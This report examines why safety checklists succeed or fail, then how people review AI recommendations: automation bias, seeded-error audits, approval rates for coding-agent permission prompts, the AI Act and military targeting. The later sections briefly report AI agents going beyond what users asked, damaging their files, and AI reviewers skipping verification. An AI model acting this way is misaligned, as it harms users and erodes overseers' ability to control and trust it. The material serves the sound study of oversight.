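Semrau, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, followed 3,274 of the observed births and found that each additional practice was associated with 22% lower odds of a baby born alive dying within a week. At two months, coached attendants were performing between five and six more of the 18 practices than the others. If each extra practice caused a 22% reduction, coaching should have cut the odds of death by about three quarters (1 − 0.78⁵·⁶ ≈ 0.75). Even the smaller gap at twelve months should have cut them by more than half. The trial would easily have detected either reduction but found neither, so the association probably overstates the practices' effect.

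So most of the association must have another cause. Staff may perform more practices in facilities that are better in other ways. Some of the association is also reverse causation, because attendants generally don't weigh a baby who has died. Among babies they weighed, 21 per 1,000 died, compared with 62 per 1,000 of the others, a difference that weighing itself can't plausibly explain. Completed surgical checklists in Utrecht looked more effective than they were for a similar reason.

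Delaney, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Unpacking the null*, looked for places where the programme might have helped. In facilities with fewer than 95 births a month, they estimated 17 deaths per 1,000 births with intensive coaching and 38 without it, excluding patients referred elsewhere. The difference could be a real benefit, but the researchers tested many characteristics after they knew the main result was negative, and such a search often turns up a difference by chance. A new trial in small facilities would settle whether the benefit is real.

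### Daily checklists in Brazil

The Brazilian trial CHECKLIST-ICU tested a broader routine in intensive care. Cavalcanti, Bozza, Machado and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention With Daily Round Checklists*, randomly assigned 118 units to usual care or a daily checklist. Staff in the checklist units went through the list on their rounds and set goals for each patient, and someone later prompted the doctors about those goals.

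In the checklist units, 32.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 34.8% in the other units. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for each unit's earlier death rate, the odds of death were practically the same (odds ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.26). Some care improved; for example, doctors avoided heavy sedation more often and used fewer central lines. But staff were no more likely to raise the head of the bed or give treatment to prevent blood clots, and patients got pneumonia from ventilators about as often.

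### Two reasons a check may not help

These programmes show that a check can fail in two ways. People may not perform it, as with most of the items in the Copenhagen operating room, or they may perform it without reducing harm to patients. The second can happen because they were already following the practice, because nobody can treat the problem they find, or because most of the harm has other causes. Coaching and discipline can get people to perform a check but can't make a poorly chosen one useful.

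A rough formula combines the conditions for success:

relative fall in harm ≈ share of the harm that the practice could affect × rise in the share of patients who receive it × share of that harm it prevents.

A programme could improve behaviour substantially and still have no visible effect on deaths if the practices it spreads can prevent only a small share of them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 90% of line infections start in ways that the Michigan practices could affect, a checklist brings those practices to an extra 50% of patients, and they prevent 80% of the infections they could affect. Infections would fall by 36% (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). If a childbirth practice could affect 30% of deaths, reached an extra 31% of women and prevented 30% of the deaths it could affect, deaths would fall by only about 3%, far too little for even a trial as large as BetterBirth to detect.

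### Few items, each tied to a known cause

Pronovost and colleagues chose five practices from a longer set of US guidelines because those five seemed to have the greatest effect on infections and the fewest barriers to use. Each practice blocks a route by which bacteria reach the blood, and the units measured the infections the practices were supposed to prevent. The childbirth checklist had more than five times as many practices and targeted many causes of death.

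This comparison favours short, focused lists, but only indirectly, because none of these studies compared a short list with a long one for the same task. Michigan also had enthusiastic leaders and regular meetings, and a line infection may be easier to prevent than a newborn's death.

Adding an item with weak evidence can also damage trust in the other items. England's programme recommended hats and masks during insertion, and some senior doctors resented this because they saw no good evidence for it. One consultant refused to ask junior doctors to wear them.

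### Answers that require someone to look

People can easily say "set" or tick "yes" without looking, but this is harder when they must give a detail that changes from case to case, such as the time of the antibiotic dose or the number on a patient's wristband. A flap setting is a weaker test because it is often the same from flight to flight, so a pilot can recite it without looking, as the first officer apparently did before the Dallas crash.

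Swain and Guttmann, relying largely on expert judgement, also estimate that checks work better when they require a measurement. Independent verification in nuclear plants follows a similar principle.

Staff can make up a number that a checklist requires, as the technicians at Vogtle did with their calibration figures. A hospital can make this riskier for staff by comparing some entries with another record, such as the time logged by a drug cabinet. It would still need a trial to find out whether more specific answers lead staff to catch more errors in surgery.

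### Blocks that stop people from going on

A physical block works even if everyone has forgotten the check. Cylinders of anaesthetic gas fit only connectors with a matching pattern of pins, which makes it difficult to attach nitrous oxide where oxygen belongs. Takeoff warnings are weaker because pilots can ignore them.

But blocks work only for conditions that a device can detect or a shape can enforce, so they don't help with the conversations on a surgical checklist. A block can also fail without anyone knowing, as the Gulfstream's throttle lock did, so someone has to test it under realistic conditions. In an emergency, a block that stops staff from continuing could harm the patient, so Michigan's rule exempted emergencies.

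Making the right action easier is often more practical than relying on a checklist to remind people of it. When Michigan's programme began, 19% of its hospitals included the antiseptic chlorhexidine in their kits for inserting lines. Six weeks after the organisers wrote to the chief executives, 64% stocked it on their line carts.

### Someone who can stop the work

In Michigan, a nurse was supposed to watch every insertion and stop any doctor who missed a step. Nurses worried that doctors would get angry with them, so the organisers invited them to phone if a doctor insisted on continuing. No nurse called, but some reported that threatening to call worked very well. A few doctors phoned to complain that the programme was encouraging nurses to rebel.

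The English unit that changed most used a similar method. Its senior doctors asked experienced nurses to watch them insert lines and interrupt if they saw a mistake, to show junior doctors that the rules applied to everyone. The unit's infection rate fell from a high level to zero. Elsewhere, a junior doctor admitted inserting lines with gloves as the only protective clothing because a particular consultant did it that way.

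WHO formally gives the surgical coordinator the same authority as the Michigan nurses had, yet surgeons at some hospitals have ignored the nurse in that role or walked away. In Michigan, by contrast, nurses had someone powerful to call. That is a plausible reason for the programme's success, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues inferred it from the organisers' experience. Nobody ran the programme without the nurses' authority to see whether infections would have fallen less.

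### Adapting the list and removing dead items

Michigan's organisers let each unit write its own checklist as long as it kept the main principles. Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist* recommends that hospitals adapt the surgical list, but the charity bases this on experience rather than on a comparison of adapted and standard lists.

*Evaluation of a countrywide implementation* (White, Baxter and colleagues, 2018) describes a programme in Madagascar in which trainers spent three days at each of 21 hospitals. Staff adapted the surgical checklist, practised using it and received pulse oximeters. Three to four months later, 65% of the 183 staff surveyed said they always used the full checklist, which is encouraging because the hospitals had rarely or never used it before. But this use was self-reported, and staff who reported using the checklist more were not significantly more likely to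 report timely antibiotics or identity checks.

Adaptation can also make a list worse. The Copenhagen department's version had 28 items, and teams spoke fewer than half of them at the right stage. At the University Hospital of Split in Croatia, managers added six times to the form, such as when the patient entered and left the room, to analyse how the hospital used its operating rooms. Those entries may be useful, but they don't protect the patient being operated on. Michigan's approach, which fixed the core but left the format open, has had better results than unrestricted editing.

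Removing items is harder to get right. A dead item might be one that can't catch an error in a particular department, such as a question about antibiotics where the team never uses them, or it might be an important check that people have stopped doing. Teams in Copenhagen hardly ever mentioned the risk of heavy bleeding, but their patients still faced it. Deleting that item would improve the compliance figures without making anyone safer.

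A long run without a catch is also weaker evidence for deleting an item than it seems. If observers watch an item performed *n* times without a catch, the catch rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 uses, that is one in 100. To show that an item catches fewer than one error in 10,000 uses, observers would need to watch about 30,000 uses without a catch. For a fault that could kill someone, a hospital will rarely have enough data to justify deletion on these grounds alone. Northwest Airlines had a sensible reason for removing its duplicate flap check eight months before the Detroit crash.

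### Feedback on what people do

Staff at the Croatian hospital completed more of the checklist after managers gave feedback on the forms. In *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*, Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues (2025) examined 1,437 checklists before and after three attempts to improve completion. The hospital's director first wrote to departments to stress that the checklist was mandatory. Four months later, department heads and head nurses heard the same message in individual meetings. Finally, the quality department discussed the completeness of the forms with department heads during its annual audit. The average share of completed entries rose from 78% to 86% after the letter, 92% after the meetings and 95% after the audit discussions.

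Completion of the staff names and signatures section improved most, from 71% to 100% straight after the director's letter. Krstulović and colleagues point out that the coordinator can fill in that section alone. Completion of the sign-out, which requires a conversation at a busy moment, reached only 88%. Nobody observed the operations, and the researchers did not measure complications.

The higher figures could mean that teams made more checks, that nurses started recording checks they had always made, or that nurses started ticking boxes for checks nobody made. The form offered "not applicable" for every question, so a coordinator could always complete it. The study shows that pressure from managers produces fuller records, but it can't show whether patients became safer.

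Feedback based on observation has better support. BetterBirth's coaches watched attendants at work and discussed what they saw, and the randomised comparison leaves little doubt that their visits changed behaviour. *Effectiveness of enhanced check during acute phase* describes a smaller study in six intensive care units, where nurses began checking how doctors inserted lines and doctors began checking the daily care of those lines. Infections fell from 10.24 to 6.33 per 1,000 catheter-days. But this before-and-after study had no comparison group, and England's experience shows that a general trend can easily produce such a fall.

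Scotland and South Carolina also gave hospitals feedback, but as part of larger programmes, so the effect of feedback alone is unknown. In England, only three of the 17 observed units displayed their infection rates, and some staff dismissed high rates as bad data; feedback helps only if people believe the figures. In BetterBirth, performance slipped within four months of the last visit, which suggests that visits need to continue in some form.

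### Planting errors to see who finds them

Even a good observer can't always tell whether a person who looks at a wristband has read it. A direct test is to place a known fault, called a seeded error, in the material under review and record whether the reviewer finds it, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

Airports routinely do this with threat image projection. Software in the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns that it was artificial, and one who lets the bag through learns that they missed it. Over time, the results give the airport a detection rate for each screener. The added pictures also make threats appear more often, which may reduce the tendency to miss things that almost never appear.

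Missing a test picture of a gun endangers nobody, but a hospital can't test its staff by planting drug errors in real patients' care, because a missed error could harm the patient. It could instead plant errors in simulated operations or practice paperwork, such as a date of birth on a form that doesn't match the wristband on a mannequin.

Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors and its teams find nine. The detection rate is 9 ÷ 20, or 45%. With so few errors, chance matters a great deal. A standard 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *n* trials, the Wilson interval, is

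[*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + z²/*n*), with z = 1.96.

For *p* = 0.45 and *n* = 20, this gives about 26% to 66%. The teams signed every form, so the signature rate is 100%. It would also be 100% if they had found all 20 errors or none:

| Errors planted | Errors found | Detection rate | 95% interval | Signature rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 45% | 26% to 66% | 100% |
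| 20 | 13 | 65% | 43% to 82% | 100% |
| 200 | 90 | 45% | 38% to 52% | 100% |

An audit with 20 planted errors can show that a perfect signature rate is misleading, but it is too small to judge most improvements. If the teams found 13 of the 20 errors after retraining, up from nine, the increase could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 45% to 65%, the hospital would need to plant about 95 errors before the retraining and another 95 after it.

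An observer can make the audit more useful by recording whether teams did each check. Suppose they did the check in 12 of the 20 cases and found nine errors. Of the 11 errors they missed, eight were missed because they skipped the check and three because they looked but didn't notice the error. Better leadership or more time might reduce the number of skipped checks, while clearer labels or a different question might help teams notice errors when they look.

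The hospital also needs to count false alarms, because a team that objects to everything would find every planted error. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the detection rate will overstate how many real errors the team catches. Staff may learn to recognise planted errors, or warn each other about them if managers use the results to punish people. Even a high detection rate shows only that a check finds errors, and BetterBirth's blood pressure readings suggest that patients benefit only if someone can act on what it finds.

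### How strong the evidence is for each feature

| Feature | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Few items, each tied to a known cause of harm | Large fall in infections with five practices in Michigan (Pronovost and colleagues), no clear effect on harm with 28 in India (Semrau and colleagues) | Moderate, but no direct comparison of short and long lists |
| An answer that requires looking or measuring | Swain and Guttmann's estimates, accident investigations | Weak, mostly expert judgement |
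| Physical blocks and warnings | Takeoffs that crews abandoned after an alarm, set against crashes where the warning or lock failed | Moderate where a device can detect the fault |
| Authority to stop | Part of Michigan's programme and of the most improved English unit (Dixon-Woods and colleagues) | Moderate to weak, with no separate test |
| Local adaptation | Michigan's fixed core and free format, self-reported use in Madagascar (White and colleagues), a long and poorly used list in Copenhagen | Weak and mixed |
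| Feedback from observation | 73% of practices performed with coaching and 42% without it in a randomised trial (Semrau and colleagues) | Strong for behaviour while coaching lasts, with no demonstrated effect on harm |
| Feedback on completed forms | Completion up from 78% to 95% in Split (Krstulović and colleagues) | Moderate for fuller records, none for better checks |
| Removal of dead items | Staff complaints about irrelevant questions, set against the Detroit crash | Very weak |
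| Seeded errors | Planted mammograms, routine use in airport screening | Strong as a way to measure detection, little evidence on harm |

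## How people review AI recommendations

Many organisations require a person to approve what an AI system proposes. For example, a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for its user, may display a command to delete a folder and wait for the developer to press "approve" or "deny". The system then logs the developer's name, the time and the answer. A radiologist who signs off an AI reading of a scan does the same kind of check, as does a staff officer who approves a plan that software has drafted.

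Reviewing an AI recommendation, like completing a surgical checklist, interrupts busy people, usually finds nothing wrong and leaves the same record whether or not anyone looked. It is harder to do well because the reviewer sees the answer before forming a view, like a nurse whose colleague holds up a syringe and says it contains 4 ml. The errors can also be harder to notice, since a wrong line of code may look like the lines around it, while a missing mark on a patient's skin is obvious to anyone who looks.

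An AI system can also produce work faster than anyone can read it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs in a period, *L* is the time a proper review of one output takes, and *C* is the reviewing time available. For example, someone with six hours a day who needs 15 minutes per item can review 24 items. If 60 arrive, they can skip 36 or give each one six minutes, and the log may show 60 approvals either way.

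Naito's model is theoretical, but it fits evidence from patent offices. When a promotion left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. If the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only about 2.6 years of growth.

### Automation bias before today's AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on its silence, instead of other available evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two errors this bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. The pilots who waited for an automatic altitude alert risked an error of omission.

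*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

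This effect may not depend on the advice coming from a machine. In another experiment in the same paper, people wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whichever label it carried. So part of the problem is seeing any answer first, as when nurses are shown an answer before they double-check it.

None of these percentages applies to every workplace. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

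### Recent experiments on catching wrong advice

In the largest recent test, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, hired 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt contained a seeded error, a clearly dangerous command displayed in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

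According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 143 testers (13.6%) refused a command. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%).

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so developers protecting their own files would probably refuse more often. But the steep fall within sessions suggests that repeated prompts wear people down, and real users also see many prompts.

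Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks participants had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the others.

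That 40% may include some extra help that people welcomed, so it is not purely an error rate. They approved an unrequested call to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post about the trip only 21% of the time. Still, about a third let the assistant read their private messages, though nobody had asked it to.

Another group of 35 wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked to decide on the unrequested actions, they approved 67%. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is weaker than in a fully randomised trial. People reported feeling in control whichever method they used.

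Confidence was also a poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 people who worked on programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent was set up to produce correct code, code with a defect that made an automated check fail, or code with a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some had run only generic checks that could not reveal the fault, and others had found evidence of it but misread it.

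Better displays may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that set out the task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Withholding the AI's conclusion may help more. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing them the AI's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and people adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not. By contrast, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a fact-checking assistant that could show people the evidence it had found without its verdict. Showing only the evidence helped people when the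 assistant's judgement was right and did no harm when it was wrong, which none of the versions that displayed a verdict achieved.

People can be useful reviewers even when they see the AI's recommendation. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who reviewed requests for court rulings against a party that had not responded. Reviewers followed some incorrect recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. They had a lot to gain from the advice because the AI was more accurate than unaided people on every legal requirement. They also judged each requirement separately, which may have given them something specific to check.

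### What software developers do at work

Software development provides the best field evidence, because developers already use AI agents every day and their tools keep detailed logs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

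These developers put much of their effort in before the agent started, writing instructions, agreeing on a plan with it and splitting the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the code, but there was a lot of it and they found it harder to understand than code they had written themselves. Each time the agent fixed a problem, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else.

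Some developers took shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done or treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Relying on passing tests would have missed Dissanayake's silent defects. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied code review across a whole company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging adds it to the program. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

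The company approached its target after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The total number had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
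| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares don't reflect how much the workload had changed. If the "before" figures match the early-2025 level, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7), while the number that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11 ≈ 9).

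Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps the missing human reviews would have caught few serious faults, or the automated reviews caught them instead. Either explanation would support the view that the company had been using its reviewers' time on checks with little value.

But this measure could easily miss a decline in quality. Developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem, and they may be slower to notice when fewer people have read the code. They can also fix a fault without reversing the change. He and colleagues see the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on outages or on how hard the code would be to maintain.

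*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the same shift in code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower when AI involvement was detected. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and to 46% for other code, so attention to human work had fallen almost as much.

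### What an approval rate can't tell us

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex. But most prompts concern safe, routine commands that an attentive user should also approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts.

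An invented example shows why the rate alone can't settle the question. Two teams each review 1,000 AI requests and approve 970:

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 30 | 150 |
| Bad requests refused | 27 | 21 |
| Good requests refused | 3 | 9 |
| Total approved | 970 | 970 |
| Bad requests approved | 3 | 129 |

Both teams approve 97% of requests, but the careless team approves 43 times as many bad ones. We can only tell the teams apart if we know how many requests were bad, and the log doesn't record that.

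Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it. A plan is easier to judge than a technical command and comes at a natural pause in the work, which may lead people to read it more carefully. But the agent may also get plans wrong more often, so the rejection rate does not prove that they do.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that the user's review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because it would otherwise have asked them hundreds of times per session. In 31, the approval prompt told users too little about what would happen, for example by naming the script the agent wanted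 to run without showing what the script would do.

People can approve fewer of an AI's actions without overseeing it less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of steps compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong, though this works only for errors that people can see.

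To know whether reviewers are paying attention, a manager needs more than a log of their answers. An expert could re-review a random sample of approved items without seeing the first decision. The manager could also check the time spent on each item, since nobody can read 400 lines of code in three seconds. The most direct way to measure detection is to plant known errors among the items and count how many the reviewers catch.

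### The duty to oversee in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

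The Act requires something close to independent verification in one case, when a system identifies someone from biometric data at a distance. Two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Whichever date applies, Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A company could satisfy an inspector with a named reviewer, a training certificate and a stop button, even if the reviewer never notices a mistake.

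Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a stricter standard, which judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

Ben Green raised a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require of them. A requirement for human review would then be another case of decoupling, and it can legitimise a flawed system, because officials can point to the reviewer when critics ask whether they should be using the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the reviewer may take the blame instead of the people who chose the system.

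Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wanted them to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and reject that case. The court-ruling experiment suggests that some agencies could produce such evidence, so Green's argument supports testing human review more than abolishing it. It could also lead an agency to drop a system that nobody can oversee.

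### Military staffs

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, but armed forces face the same problem with less time and higher stakes. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in national security in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from an AI system and others from a human analyst.

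People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If this holds for officers, a short introductory course could make them trust the software too much. But the participants were members of the public who faced no real threat and had no commander.

Reporting from the war in Gaza describes review under much greater pressure. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. They also said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

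The Israeli military disputed this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it complied with international law and the military's own rules.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without records of what the analysts did. If the sources are right, the check could catch a woman the system marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. A log of such approvals would show that a person had reviewed every target, even though most errors would still get through. If the military is right, its analysts used separate evidence, so the time they spent on Lavender's output would be a poor measure of the whole review.

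The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but they do not specify how long this should take or how many people must take part. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that autonomous weapons undergo realistic testing. Because the directive applies to weapon systems, it does not set rules for software that only recommends plans to a headquarters.

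### An objection or "none"

Suppose a headquarters adopts its own rule for software that recommends courses of action, such as which route a supply convoy should take. For each recommendation, an officer must record an objection or write "none". The software gives a planning cell of five officers 1,000 recommendations a year. Ten of the recommendations contain a serious flaw, such as a route over a bridge that is too weak for the vehicles.

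Each officer reviews 200 recommendations a year and can expect two to be flawed. An officer who always writes "none" without reading will be right 99% of the time. Writing "none" takes a second, whereas an objection requires an argument and may annoy the commander. "None" is also as uninformative as the surgical checklist's "I have no special concern".

The form could ask officers to name the assumption most likely to fail and the source they used to check it, such as an engineer's report on the bridge. These answers are harder to give without reviewing the recommendation. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends a similar field in which people justify a decision in their own words, but offers no experiment to support it. Officers could start pasting in stock sentences, so someone would have to read the answers.

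An officer who looks up the bridge's strength in the same database the software used will probably repeat the software's mistake. Even if the officer uses a separate source, reading the recommendation first may make the route seem reasonable. Officers could instead study the mission and the evidence, write down their preferred route and its main risk, and only then open the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice reduces over-reliance.

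Writing first takes longer. Suppose officers who see the recommendation first spend 5 minutes on it and catch three of the ten flaws, while those who write first spend 25 minutes and catch six:

| | Extra time per year | Extra flaws caught | Time per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write first for all 1,000 recommendations | 333 hours | 3 | 111 hours |
| Write first for the 200 riskiest, if they contain six of the ten flaws | 67 hours | 1.8 | 37 hours |

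A commander might spend 37 hours of staff time to keep a convoy off a failing bridge, but not to save it a short detour. These numbers are invented, and a real headquarters would have to measure its own. Officers who have committed to a route may also defend it against a better recommendation, so the test should count how often they reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice.

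Writing first also produces a more useful record than a log of "none" entries, because an auditor could see how often officers gave up a right answer after reading the software's.

An objection must also have consequences. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (they are not exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. If the convoy leaves while the officer's objection sits in a file, the officer has no power to intervene.

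The headquarters could require the commander to answer any objection in writing before the plan goes ahead, except in emergencies. A junior officer could then cite this rule, just as the nurses in Michigan could phone the programme's organisers. But most officers will still write "none" if every mistaken objection damages their careers.

The headquarters could test the review by planting flawed recommendations during exercises, where nobody would act on them for real. Some should be as plausible as Dissanayake's silent defects, because officers could catch every obvious error and still miss the dangerous ones. The exercise should also include sound recommendations so that the headquarters can count false alarms. As with the hospital's seeded errors, 20 planted flaws would be too few for firm conclusions, so the cell would need to repeat the test.

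### When sampling or automated checks do better

For some decisions, asking a person to approve every item may be a waste of their attention. Anthropic's test with the dangerous command allows a direct comparison, because its figures show how often the testers and the automated check agreed:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

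The automated check alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. Adding the person's decision would have raised the total to 943, an improvement of about half a percentage point. If people had caught the commands that the machine missed at the same rate as they caught commands overall, they would have added about 16 catches instead of six. A second check also adds less than its overall success rate would suggest when two people check the same valve.

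Automated checks also have weaknesses. According to Anthropic, an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually classified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. An attentive user knows what they meant, which is information the check lacks. Anthropic says that someone who carefully reviews every action might be worse off with the automated check, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

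AI reviewers can also trust too easily. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI systems reviewed drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When told the error rate was 3%, the systems looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in every review and no wrong figure reached the client. A company that replaces human reviewers with AI should therefore still plant errors for the AI to find.

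People could instead review a random sample thoroughly. *Counting the Bandages* recommends that an organisation stop reviewing a type of task only after a run of audits finds no error. The number of audits follows the same 3 ÷ *n* rule as for deleting a checklist item. At 20 minutes each, the 300 audits needed to rule out an error rate above one in 100 would take 100 hours. The 30,000 needed for one in 10,000 would take 10,000 hours, which few organisations could spare. The organisation would also have to start again after a major change to the AI system, because the old results might no longer apply.

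Reviewing only a sample of AI recommendations suits mistakes that are easy to reverse, such as a badly worded product description. It can't protect a patient or convoy whose case falls outside the sample. For decisions like these, an organisation could run automated checks on every recommendation and have people review the cases with the most at stake.

Reviewers may also prefer to check selectively. Faas and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 exam answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to misgrade.
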